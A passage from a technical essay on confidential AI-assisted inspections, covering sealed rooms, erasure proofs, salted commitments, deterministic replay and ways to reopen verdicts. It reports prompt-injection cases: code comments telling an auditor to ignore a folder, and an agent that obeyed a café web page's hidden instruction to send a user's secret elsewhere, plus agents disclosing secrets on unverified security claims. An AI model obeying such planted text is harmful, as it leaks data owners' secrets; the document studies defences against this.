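The parts that both sides must inspect are mostly simple optical components. A splitter fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that both carry the same light, and a microscope is enough to check it. One-way links carry the files in and let nothing back out by the same route. The inspecting party's computer could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light it sends out. To prevent this, the inspected party converts each outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, then sends it on at a time it chooses. A splitter returns a copy to the inspecting party, which can check that nobody changed its output.

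Some information can still get out when the computers disagree. The inspecting party's computer could give a wrong answer on purpose to block the verdict, and the blocked verdict would act as a fifth word alongside the four permitted ones. One attempt can therefore reveal log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, instead of two. If the parties allow three retries, there are 17 possible outcomes (four words on each of four attempts, or no verdict), which is about 4.1 bits. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

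Honest computers can also produce different outputs from the same language model, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently. If each computer independently gave a different word from the others in 1% of honest runs, about 3% of inspections would end in a false alarm. Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, such as the type of chip and the way software divides up the work, so that the other computers can reproduce the same arithmetic exactly. This slows them down, though for 400 kB of files the delay should be tolerable.

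The main benefit for retention is that the computers never have to leave the room. The inspecting party's machine has read all the developer's files, and the developer has no reason to believe it has erased them, but this doesn't matter if the machine stays in the room or the developer destroys it there. Leaving the machine behind costs the inspecting party a server per inspection, unless it reuses the room for later visits to the same developer or can show that the machine is empty. The developer will also have unlimited time with the hardware, so the inspecting party shouldn't bring a machine that contains its own secrets.

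Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. The draft leaves open how to install the equipment securely, how to supply power without letting signals out through the cables, and which device should feed in the files when neither side trusts the other's device. Leaks from this room would do more harm than leaks from an ordinary data centre, since even a few leaked bits might matter. But the room might hold as few as three racks, so the parties could guard it far more heavily.

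The running example doesn't need all of this if a regulator is inspecting a company. One server at the company's site would be enough, with inspectors present throughout to make it difficult to forge a verdict. Between two rival states, the extra computers are worth paying for, because with a single server, one side would have to rely on a chip that the other has had ample opportunity to tamper with.

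## Showing that the copies are gone

After the power cut that ends the run, the developer must still decide whether to believe that its files are gone. It can ask for seven kinds of evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, where stronger evidence requires less trust in the party the developer fears.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a copy could still survive |
|---|---|---|
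| A promise to delete | Who is to blame if a copy turns up | Nobody has checked anything |
| A review by an outside firm | The settings and code were sound when the reviewers looked | Someone changes them later, or the reviewers missed a part |
| Attested software that discards its state | Which program ran, and so what it should have deleted | A bug in the program, or a forged signature |
| A search for planted markers | Careless copies exist, if the search finds any | The copy is in another place or another form |
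| Destroying the key to encrypted data | Nobody can read the stored copy, if no other key exists | Someone kept 32 bytes |
| Overwriting under test | The machine had little room left for old data | The copy sits in the part that the test can't reach |
| Destroying the machine or leaving it with the developer | The inspecting party can't read anything left inside it | The copy left the machine earlier |

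The order of the middle rows can change. A report that a key was destroyed is probably weaker evidence than a careful marker search if it comes from a chip the developer doesn't trust. The promise is also more useful than its position suggests, because it is the only item that covers copies outside the machine.

### Promises, reviews and attested software

If a promise to delete the copies is broken, the developer can sue. That helps when a regulator inspects a company, but very little when one state inspects another. Courts can also override the promise, as when a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had told users it would delete.

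A review provides evidence only about the parts of the system the reviewers examined, at the time they examined them, and even NCC Group's review of Google's service had gaps. A review is most useful before the first inspection, when the parties can still change the design.

Attestation lets the developer check that the program now running is the one the reviewers read. If that program keeps everything in volatile memory and has no code for saving it, the data should vanish when the power goes off. The developer still has to trust that the reviewers read the code correctly and that the signing key is secret, and attackers have extracted such keys from similar chips. Attestation also covers only software, so it would not reveal a recording device like the one in the *TEE.fail* attack.

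### What planted markers can show

A marker search takes the least work of any test done on the machine itself. If a random marker like LLAnalyzer's turns up on a disk after the wipe, a copy survived.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, partly because the searchers may not be very good. The parties can measure how good they are by having a third person hide 50 leftovers in different forms, such as a compressed log, a list of token numbers and a fragment of swap space. If the searchers find 45, they would probably miss at least a tenth of real leftovers, and may well miss more, because the third person only hides things in places that somebody thought of.

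Some leaks also happen only occasionally, such as when the program crashes at a particular point. If a leak occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of *k* clean rehearsals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*k*. A hundred clean rehearsals are therefore compatible with a leak in 3% of runs, and lowering that to 1% takes about 300.

Deliberate copying is a more serious problem than either of these. An operator who wants to keep the files can encrypt them first, so that a search for the marker finds nothing. The operator can also behave well in rehearsals and copy only the real files. The developer can make this second tactic harder by sending convincing dummy files in some runs and not saying which runs are real until the search is over, but that doesn't help against encryption.

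Markers can still be useful long after the inspection. The developer could add a comment to its real code that mentions an invented project name, using a different name for each inspection. If one of these names later appears in a rival's documents or its model's output, the developer knows that a copy survived and which inspection it came from. The inspecting party would have to agree to this, because the comment must be in the files before the developer hands over the files' hash. The method also works only if the copy surfaces, and a state intelligence service would presumably keep it hidden.

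### Destroying the key

The July 2025 draft of Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three levels of wiping. *Clearing* overwrites every location that a user can reach, which protects against someone reading the device in the ordinary way. *Purging* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the device usable. *Destroying* also makes recovery infeasible for such a laboratory, and it ruins the device. The draft assumes that a state can have such a laboratory, so between rival states only purging or destroying is enough.

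The final version replaced the draft in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement of the *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), it leaves most techniques to outside standards such as IEEE 2883 and adds advice on trusting vendors' wiping methods and on keys managed outside the device.

Destroying an encryption key, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, can count as purging. It usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk. It works only if encryption was on before the first secret reached the device, and if someone knows where every key is stored and destroys every copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on it if a backup or a third party may hold a key, unless the organisation is very sure how that key was stored and managed.

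Destroying the key leaves a suspicious developer with no visible change to inspect, because the encrypted data stays where it was. The developer can confirm that the machine no longer decrypts the files, but not that nobody else has the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, 1/12,500 the size of the files, and an operator could write it on a card as 64 characters.

The evidence is stronger if a chip created the key and never released it, though the developer must then trust the chip.

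### Overwriting, and the space that users can't reach

Chandramouli and Hibbard say that overwriting data typically hinders its recovery, even in a good laboratory, and that the old habit of overwriting a disk many times with special patterns adds very little. But overwriting may miss some data on a solid-state drive, which has spare cells that it swaps in as others wear out. In their example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900 GB. Old data may remain in the other 124 GB, which has room for 310,000 copies of the running example's files.

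Many drives have a built-in command that also wipes the spare cells, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. Checking that it worked may mean reading the status that the wiping tool reports. If the machine's owner is suspected of keeping copies, this check relies on a report that the owner could have faked.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure replaces the status message with a test. If a machine can show that it has filled its memory with new data, there is no room left for the old data. The version that Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) describe in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* works like this, with the developer asking the questions:

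1. The developer sends a short random number that the machine has never seen.
2. The machine uses it to compute a very long series of values and writes them over its memory. Each value is a hash of the position *n* and of several earlier values: L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ)), where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Nobody can compute a value without first having the earlier ones.
3. The developer asks for the value at a random location. The deadline is long enough for the machine to look the value up but too short for it to compute the value again.
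4. They repeat this many times. The machine passes if every answer is correct and on time.

A machine that stored other data in place of some values fails whenever the developer asks for one of the missing values. If it kept a fraction *s* of the values, its chance of passing *r* rounds is at most about *s*^*r*. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory that is hiding 6 KB of malware. Its chance of passing 112 rounds is 0.94^112, or about one in a thousand.

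Memory-erasure protocols were first studied for cheap networked devices that may be infected with malware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces this research back to 2010 and compares seven protocols on three small microcontrollers. All were feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. The protocols differ in how much memory they can prove erased. For a device with 8 KB of memory, 71 rounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating, the newest could guarantee erasure of about 90%, and one older design only about 3%.

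Both teams check that the device is full of new data, because filling it removes malware. They don't try to stop a laboratory from recovering faint traces of the old data, and Bursuc and colleagues say that their protocols are not data-erasure tools.

### Amodo's tests on AI servers

In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo Design tried the method on data-centre hardware, and samdorey reported the results in *Memory Wipes*. The first estimate of the time needed to fill the memory was discouraging. Memory of 130 GiB holds about 4.4 billion values of 32 bytes each. Many values in the series are easy to recompute, so a cheater could throw those away and rebuild them on request. To prevent this, the machine must keep only the hard ones, and it computes about 2,084 values for every one it keeps. Filling the memory therefore requires 9.1 trillion hashes, which would take more than 61 hours at the measured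 speed of 40.9 million per second.

Amodo cut the time by splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own shorter series. A shorter series wastes less work, but it also takes fewer steps to rebuild a missing value, so the chunks can't be too small. Amodo assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond. A cheater can compute

*q* = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

in that time. The method is secure as long as *q* is smaller than γ, the least number of hashes needed to rebuild a value. The construction only allows powers of two, and the next one up is γ = 65,536. Extra processors don't help the cheater much, because each of those steps needs the result of the one before. A chip that hashed 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's would be enough to break the condition, though, so the margin is fairly thin.

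Scaling up from these tests, Amodo estimates that the main and GPU memory of a GB200 tray, a server unit in Nvidia's large AI racks, would take 43 minutes. Amodo's first published figures were wrong because they left out part of the security requirement. Disks are much slower. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second slowed down after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second. At that rate, the 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours.

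Some memory always goes unwiped, because the wiping program needs an operating system and drivers to run. Amodo thinks a stripped-down system could keep this part below 1 GiB. The machine has to fill the rest of its memory all at once, or it could move the old data from one part to another ahead of the wipe. It could also keep the data on another machine on the network. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server's memory takes one or two microseconds, well within a one-millisecond deadline, so the parties should disconnect the machine before testing it.

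Timing could help show where the new data is stored. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, made a GPU hash data so fast that the data had to be in the GPU's own memory, because data stored elsewhere would arrive too slowly. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

### When the secret is small

Amodo built its test for an inspecting party that suspects the inspected party of running hidden AI work, which needs a lot of memory. The 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 14% of a server with 1 TB of memory, and 20 random checks would expose them with 95% probability.

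After an inspection the roles reverse. The developer now asks the questions, the auditor's machine has to prove that it has erased the files, and the thing it might be hiding is 400 kB. That is a fraction 4 × 10⁻⁷ of 1 TB. To catch it with 95% probability, the developer needs *r* checks, where

(1 − 4 × 10⁻⁷)^*r* = 0.05

which gives *r* ≈ 7.5 million. At one check per millisecond this takes about two hours, twice the limit in the deletion requirement, although a faster link would shorten it. The 112 checks that were enough for the malware would catch the files about once in 22,000 attempts.

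Those figures are also a little too favorable, because Bursuc and colleagues prove the simple formula only for cheaters who never guess. If cheaters can guess, the proof counts each 256-bit value as only 256 − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* bits, where *m* is the number of values. With 1 TB of memory and Amodo's *q*, that comes to about 206 bits. The proof therefore doesn't cover a cheater who gives up less than about a fifth of the memory, and 400 kB is far less than that.

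A better method for a single server is to check all of its memory. The developer streams fresh random data into the machine until its memory is full, then has the machine return all of it. The machine can't recompute random data, so it must have stored it. If the machine has room for *C* bits in total and returns *n* random bits correctly, it can have kept at most about *C* − *n* bits of anything else. (It could guess a few of the random bits, but each guessed bit halves its chance of passing.) This works without a deadline and however clever the cheater is, as long as the machine has no outside help.

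Amodo rejected streaming because filling a whole 500 TB rack would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. But filling 1 TB at that speed takes 20 seconds, and reading it back takes another 20. The developer doesn't need to store the data, since it can generate the stream from a secret key and regenerate it for the comparison.

This leaves *C* − *n*, the space that the test can't fill. If it is 1 GiB, it could hold about 2,700 copies of the files. Even if engineers shrank it a hundredfold, it could hold 26. The developer couldn't rule out hidden copies by asking for a hash of this space to confirm that it contains exactly the agreed operating system. A cheater could make room for the files by compressing the operating system by 0.04%, and ordinary software compresses far more than that.

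So a proof of erasure can't show that 400 kB is gone, at least with anything like today's software. It is still useful against large leftovers, such as the 33 GB cache. For the files themselves, cutting the power is more effective, because the unwiped 1 GiB is mostly volatile memory, which loses its contents without electricity. The developer can cut the power itself and open the case to check that nobody has fitted a battery. After that, the most likely hiding places are the firmware chips, which an overwriting test of main memory doesn't cover.

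### Leaving the machine behind, or destroying it

Leaving the machine with the developer, as in Cankaya's sealed room, gives the strongest evidence in the table because it doesn't depend on finding every copy.

The inspecting party may want its hardware back, in which case the two sides can try to separate the parts that keep data without power from those that don't. Chandramouli and Hibbard mention that vendors often document which parts do in a "statement of volatility", though the descriptions vary by vendor. The developer could keep the disks, motherboard and network card and return the rest. But the GPU, usually the most expensive part, has its own firmware storage, so this saves less than one might hope.

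Physically destroying the machine suits parties that each have something to hide from the other. The NIST draft recommends against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern device can hold a lot of data. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can also leave readable portions. Burning, melting and disintegrating are more thorough. The developer's staff should keep the machine in sight from the end of the run until it is in the furnace, because circuit boards look much alike and someone could swap them.

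### Copies that left earlier

Every test in this section examines the machine after the run. If someone had already sent a copy out over a cable or radio signal, or carried one out of the room, the machine could be clean and pass every test. The inspecting party would still have the files even if the developer watched the machine being destroyed. No later test can rule this out, so the evidence has to come from controlling the run, with no outside connection, a closed room and the developer's own staff watching.

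A longer run also gives a tampered server more time to leak the files. They contain 3.2 million bits, so sending them all within one minute takes about 53,000 bits per second. Suppose the server could send only 100 bits per second, for example by varying its power use. In a minute it would leak 750 bytes, enough for a few valuable settings, such as the 23% limit on synthetic data, but not for the code. During a 24-hour wipe, it could send all 400 kB in the first nine hours. A slow wipe on a machine that still has power can therefore be worse than no wipe, so the parties should cut the power first and test afterwards.

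### How AI agents respond to the evidence

A developer might let its own AI agent decide what to reveal, as the inventor does in Stephenson and colleagues' bargaining scheme. The value of the evidence then depends on how well the agent judges it. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested that judgement in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, after an earlier experiment in which they let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in protected sessions. They had expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

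In the new experiment, each of ten models acted as an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked it for the technical details. The models had to balance progress on a deal against the risk of a leak. Each model did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four situations, making 2,000 runs across all models. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

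| What the agent learned | Mean of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| It is in a TEE (a bare claim) | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 | 0.894 |
| The same claim, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 | 0.926 |
| The same claim, but the check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.437 |

One unsupported claim in the prompt raised average disclosure by almost half. Adding a successful check raised it by only another 0.023. The models differed widely, with seven disclosing more after the check passed and three disclosing less. GPT-4o disclosed far less, for no obvious reason. A failed check reduced every model's disclosure, by between 40% and 99%.

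Bottazzi and Park didn't run the agents in a real TEE, and they wrote the results of the check in advance. They also treat disclosure as a measure of how safe the agent thinks it is, which may not hold for every model. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that an inspecting party with no protection could get most of the extra disclosure just by claiming to have it.

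An agent that receives the word "verified" can't determine whether the check took place. A developer that uses an agent should have an ordinary program on the developer's own hardware check the attestation and control the files. GPT-5.2 still disclosed a lot after the check had failed, which the program would have prevented by refusing to send anything.

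## Keeping a verdict open to challenge after deletion

Once the parties have wiped or destroyed everything, nobody can find out how the auditor reached its verdict. If it answered *breach*, the developer might insist that it misread a test script. If it answered *compliant*, a whistleblower might report a year later that the code contained a comment with instructions for the auditor to ignore one folder, or that someone paid the operator to load a different model. A full record of the run would settle either dispute, but it would also contain the 400 kB of secrets that the wipe had to remove.

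The case for keeping a record is stronger the more often auditors err and the more depends on their verdicts. If an auditor wrongly accuses 2% of honest developers, 500 inspections of honest developers produce about ten false accusations, and without a record nobody can tell these from the true ones. Bribery is also more tempting when no one can ever review the auditor's work.

The case for deletion is that disputes are rare, while a stored record is at risk every day. If 1% of inspections end in a dispute, the other 99% of records are never needed to settle one, but they can still be stolen or obtained by court order. An archive of many developers' code would also be a better target than any one developer's code.

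The same conflict appears in the IETF's *RFC 9901*, a 2025 internet standard for digital credentials such as electronic identity documents. The IETF recommends that whoever checks a credential not store it afterwards, because keeping the result may be enough, but it allows exceptions, for example where the law requires an audit trail. It also warns that signed data is especially dangerous to leak, because anyone can confirm that it is genuine. A buyer could likewise use a signed transcript of an inspection to confirm that stolen training code was real.

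One way to reduce the conflict is to leave the record with the party that already owns the secrets. In Cankaya's system, the inspected party keeps the plaintext.

### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies this idea to AI auditors. The inspecting party's agent plans the questions, the inspected party's agent supplies the files, and the auditor runs between them in a TEE. The auditor creates its keys at start-up and keeps no data after the session ends, so nothing it reads can affect a later audit. It can answer only *true*, *false*, *unsure* or *error*, and a fixed filter blocks anything else. In Rowstron's example, a session allows 40 questions, with 50 file requests or searches per question.

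Before the session, the inspected party hashes every file, lists the hashes, and hashes the list. It also signs a ticket containing a random number, the time and the limits on questions. These start a chain of hashes:

H₀ = H(hash of the list ‖ ticket)

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's *i*-th request for data and aᵢ is what it received. The auditor and the inspected party each compute the chain and sign it as they go. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so neither side can alter an old message without changing every later hash. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the auditor aborts the session.

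For each answer, the inspected party signs the latest chain value together with the verdict, and the auditor adds its own signature and the question. The inspecting party receives this signed record as proof. At the end, the auditor writes a log of the questions, the material it read and its reasoning, and encrypts it to the inspected party's key. Both sides get a copy, but only the inspected party can open it. The inspected party also stores every message in what Rowstron calls an evidence locker.

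An inspected party can still hide an instruction to the auditor in its code, and Rowstron accepts that this may work. But the instruction must be in the files before the session starts, and once the auditor reads it, it becomes part of the signed chain. The inspecting party can also ask the auditor whether the files contain such an instruction, although the instruction may control that answer too.

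In Rowstron's local mode, a small open-weight model runs inside the TEE and nothing leaves it. In the remote mode, the auditor sends what it reads to a stronger commercial model through the inspected party's account, so that the party's existing contract with the provider applies. Rowstron tested only the remote mode, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and simulated the TEE because the test machine's processor lacked one. The tests therefore measure how well the auditor judges code but don't test confidentiality.

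The auditor first examined Rowstron's own code against a draft of the paper and noticed that the code lacked the question limits the draft described. Rowstron then audited 21 public codebases that accompany computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The inspecting party's agent had to find out whether the code implemented the paper, had produced the paper's results, and was complete and tested, as well as how good the code was and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, and the agent asked the auditor 23 to 54 questions.

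On the first question, 18 codebases got a yes, two a "partial" and one a no. On the second, 19 got a yes. Rowstron read the five unfavourable answers and thought they were correct. In one case the experiment scripts were missing, but the paper had pointed readers to a different branch of the code. A developer could similarly hand over the wrong folder, and the list of hashes would then show which files the auditor had seen.

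As a control, Rowstron gave the inspecting party's agent a paper that didn't match the code. All 42 answers to the first two questions were then no, as they should be. The other three questions don't depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. (Rowstron gives this as less than 20%, which is true only of all 105 answers.)

Rowstron asked Gemini CLI for a second opinion, giving it the code, the papers and the earlier verdicts. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions but disputed 11 of the 63 answers to the last three, which left room for judgement. In two of the 11 cases, it found no trace of the custom cryptography that the original verdict had criticised. The agreement is weak evidence, because both auditors used Google's models and the second had seen the first one's verdicts. The disagreements show why an accused developer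 would want an appeal, since a rule about "research that substantially speeds up AI development" also leaves room for judgement.

### When the record goes missing

Only the inspected party can reopen a case under this scheme. A developer has strong reason to produce the record if it received a false *breach* verdict, and to lose the record if it tricked the auditor into answering *compliant*. Records held by the owner are therefore much better for correcting false alarms than for correcting missed breaches.

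Without the record, the inspecting party can still prove that the agreed auditor gave a certain answer to a certain question, and that the developer signed it. It can also expose a doctored record, which would not reproduce the signed chain value, but it can't prove what any file contained. It can't read its encrypted copy of the log without the developer's key. Keeping that copy also fails the running example's deletion requirement, which assumes an examiner with unlimited time, so the inspecting party should keep only a hash of the encrypted log.

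The agreement could count a missing record as a breach, but honest developers lose files too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers tricked the auditor and all 50 say their records are lost, while 2% of the 950 honest ones really lose theirs. Then 19 of the 69 developers penalized, more than a quarter, would be honest. If every developer must store two copies at separate sites, and the losses are independent, an honest developer would lose both only once in 2,500 cases. Fewer than 1% of the developers penalized would then be honest.

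### Hash commitments

All these checks depend on the inspecting party holding a fingerprint of files it can't read. A plain hash is a poor fingerprint when the content is easy to guess. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, point out that a computer can now recover a Social Security number from its hash in seconds by hashing the possible numbers until one matches. The developer's limit on synthetic data is much easier to recover. If a log entry gives it as a whole percentage and the rest of the line is predictable, there are only 101 possibilities to try.

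The long random number that the developer adds before hashing, called a salt, prevents this. The result is a hash commitment:

*c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*)

The developer hands over *c* and keeps the content *m* and the salt *r*. If *r* has 256 random bits, someone who guesses *m* correctly still can't confirm it without also guessing *r*. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The developer can't substitute different content, because finding another pair with the same hash is infeasible. The developer must keep the salt as carefully as the file, because it can't open the commitment without both.

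The developer should use fresh salts for every inspection. Without them, an unchanged file would have the same hash each time, so the inspecting party could see which files had changed since its last visit.

Committing to each file separately also lets a developer reveal one disputed script without revealing the others. RFC 9901 uses salted hashes this way to let someone prove one detail in a credential, such as an address, without showing the rest. It also recommends adding dummy hashes where the number of items could reveal something.

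Logs that contain only hashes also need salts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for safety engineers that by default stores the hash of each prompt and response instead of the text. This protects long passages well, but if the hash had no salt, an attacker could quickly recover an auditor's note such as "synthetic share 0.23" by guessing.

### Replaying the run

If the parties can repeat a run exactly, they don't need a record of it. After the run, only the developer keeps its files and salts, so the inspecting party holds no secrets. Both sides keep the public weights, prompt, software image and settings. If someone disputes the verdict, the parties load everything onto a clean server under the same ten-step procedure and check whether they get the same output.

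The outputs may differ, as with the different computers in Cankaya's sealed room, because rounding makes the result depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. GPUs add in whichever order is fastest for the hardware and the number of requests being handled. A tiny difference can change which token the model outputs, and all the text after that token may then differ.

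Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software and always took the most likely token. The models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. After the researchers fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation, only one of the twelve combinations of model and test still showed a difference, in 0.08% of its problems.

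Small settings can also change the results. One model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, and when the tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the results for up to 37.6% of the prompts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what the parties would have to record, including the exact bytes of the prompt, the driver versions, the GPU layout, the number formats, the state of the cache and the order of requests. It describes these records as necessary but not a guarantee.

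Repeating a run is much easier on identical hardware. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the model, software and device are fixed and the GPU routines are suitable, a checker can rerun the model and test for exact equality. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed, as the running example's server does.

The parties should test the software they plan to use, because a setting called "deterministic" may not give repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes meant to be repeatable. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches with Gemma 3 4B when the researchers changed how the program grouped or divided the work. Their own program, partly verified with machine-checked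 proofs, matched bit for bit in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, compilers or number formats.

The parties therefore need either a second server of the same type for as long as anyone may challenge a verdict, or software that produces the same bits on any hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose whole training run anyone can repeat exactly on ordinary processors and on Nvidia or Apple GPUs, although its main operations ran several times slower than the standard ones. That slowdown could be acceptable for an inspection that takes minutes.

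A remote auditor is harder to replay. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, doesn't promise exact replay of models on other companies' servers, because those models change. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and checks that the result falls within a numerical tolerance. A tolerance is reasonable for a busy commercial service, but it leaves room for dispute. *EigenAI* (2026), which settles disputes by running the model again, requires exact equality because otherwise honest disagreement looks the same as cheating.

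Tool use also makes an audit harder to replay. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a replay needs frozen tool responses and a rule for handling any new request the agent makes. An offline auditor searching a fixed set of files mostly avoids this problem.

An exact replay would expose an operator who had swapped the model or forged the verdict, provided the replay runs on a machine the operator doesn't control. A replay can't correct the auditor's mistakes, because the same model reading the same files will make them again, and a hidden instruction that fooled the model will fool it again. A deterministic result can still be wrong, and Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that always returns zeros.

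Replays can also deter bribery when nobody has complained. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, study a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that it did the work. The company commits to each training step with a salted hash and seals the whole record. Only then does a random draw decide which steps the checker recomputes. If *k* of *N* records are false and the checker draws *s*, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

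1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. A regulator could use the same method on a year's inspections. Replaying 10 out of 200 would find a single forged verdict 5% of the time, and at least one of ten forged verdicts 41% of the time. Catching one of the ten with 90% probability takes about 41 replays.

Choosing suspicious-looking records more often may backfire. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it cut checking time by roughly half or more when the cheating left unusual traces, but when the cheating looked normal, checking took 38% longer than with a plain random draw.

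### Ways to reopen a case

| Method | What someone must have kept | What it can reveal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Files, salts and settings | A swapped model or forged verdict | The developer |
| Second auditor | Files and salts | Mistakes, and tricks aimed at one model | The developer |
| Fresh inspection | Nothing | A breach that is still going on | The developer, by refusing or cleaning up |
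| Split key | An encrypted record and enough shares of its key | Everything in the record | Whoever stores the record, or enough shareholders |
| Investigator agent | A full record | Why the auditor reached its verdict | Whoever stores the record |

The natural way to correct a mistake is to use a second auditor. The second auditor should use a model from a different company, since related models tend to make the same errors, and it should run under the same deletion rules. The developer opens its commitments inside the server so the software can confirm that the second auditor is reading the same files as the first. Each extra verdict reveals up to two more bits of information.

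A fresh inspection needs no stored material but shows only how things stand now. It would catch a banned training programme that was still running but miss one that the developer had finished and deleted.

Splitting the key stops the developer from burying the evidence alone. The auditor's software encrypts a full record and divides the key so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it. To do this, it treats the key *s* as a number and draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at *s*:

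f(*x*) = *s* + *a x* (mod *p*)

where *a* is random and *p* is a large prime. The developer gets f(1), the inspecting party f(2) and a neutral third party f(3). Two points fix a line, so any two holders can find *s*. For instance, 2f(1) − f(2) = *s*. One point alone is consistent with every possible key. Verifiable versions of the scheme also let the holders check that their shares fit together, which they should do before the server is wiped.

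This method conflicts most directly with deletion, because the whole record continues to exist. The inspecting party and the third party could open it secretly, and a court could order them to open it. The third party must be someone neither side can bribe or pressure, which is hard to arrange between rival states. If the developer stores the encrypted record, it is harder for the others to open it secretly, but the developer can refuse to hand it over.

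In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) by default. Before any of the data leaves, the software must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident record that the user can read. Shiina and colleagues propose letting an AI read this record so that people don't have to.

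In the demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it, and the agent obeyed. The user found the request in the log and asked the service provider to investigate. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE and wrote a report that blamed the web page and left out the secret. The system also logged that report before the provider received it.

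Logging added 0.44% to the average time of 723 test tasks, and all 13,402 of the agent's outside requests matched an entry in the log. But the log reveals a leak only after it has happened, and if too many of the log's machines crash, no one can authenticate the old records. The provider also runs the log and can withhold or lose it, and Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that the user may be unable to tell which. They assume that a provider won't cheat when users could detect it. That may hold for a company with customers to lose, but a rival state might accept being caught to get the code.

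An inspection could use the investigator without the inspecting party keeping anything. The developer stores the encrypted record, loads it into a clean, sealed server when a dispute arises, and reads the report before it leaves the server. A 150-word report, the limit in the demonstration, could carry about 750 bits at one bit per letter, so having the investigator choose from a fixed list of causes would be safer. The investigator is also a language model, so the instruction that fooled the auditor may fool it too.

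In the running example, the parties could agree that either side may demand a replay within two years, followed by a second auditor if the replay matches. During that time, the developer would store two copies of its files and salts, and the inspecting party would keep the verdict, the commitments and the list of settings. A record of the auditor's reasoning adds little, since an exact replay recreates it inside the server. After two years, the developer could delete its copies and the inspecting party could delete its commitments.
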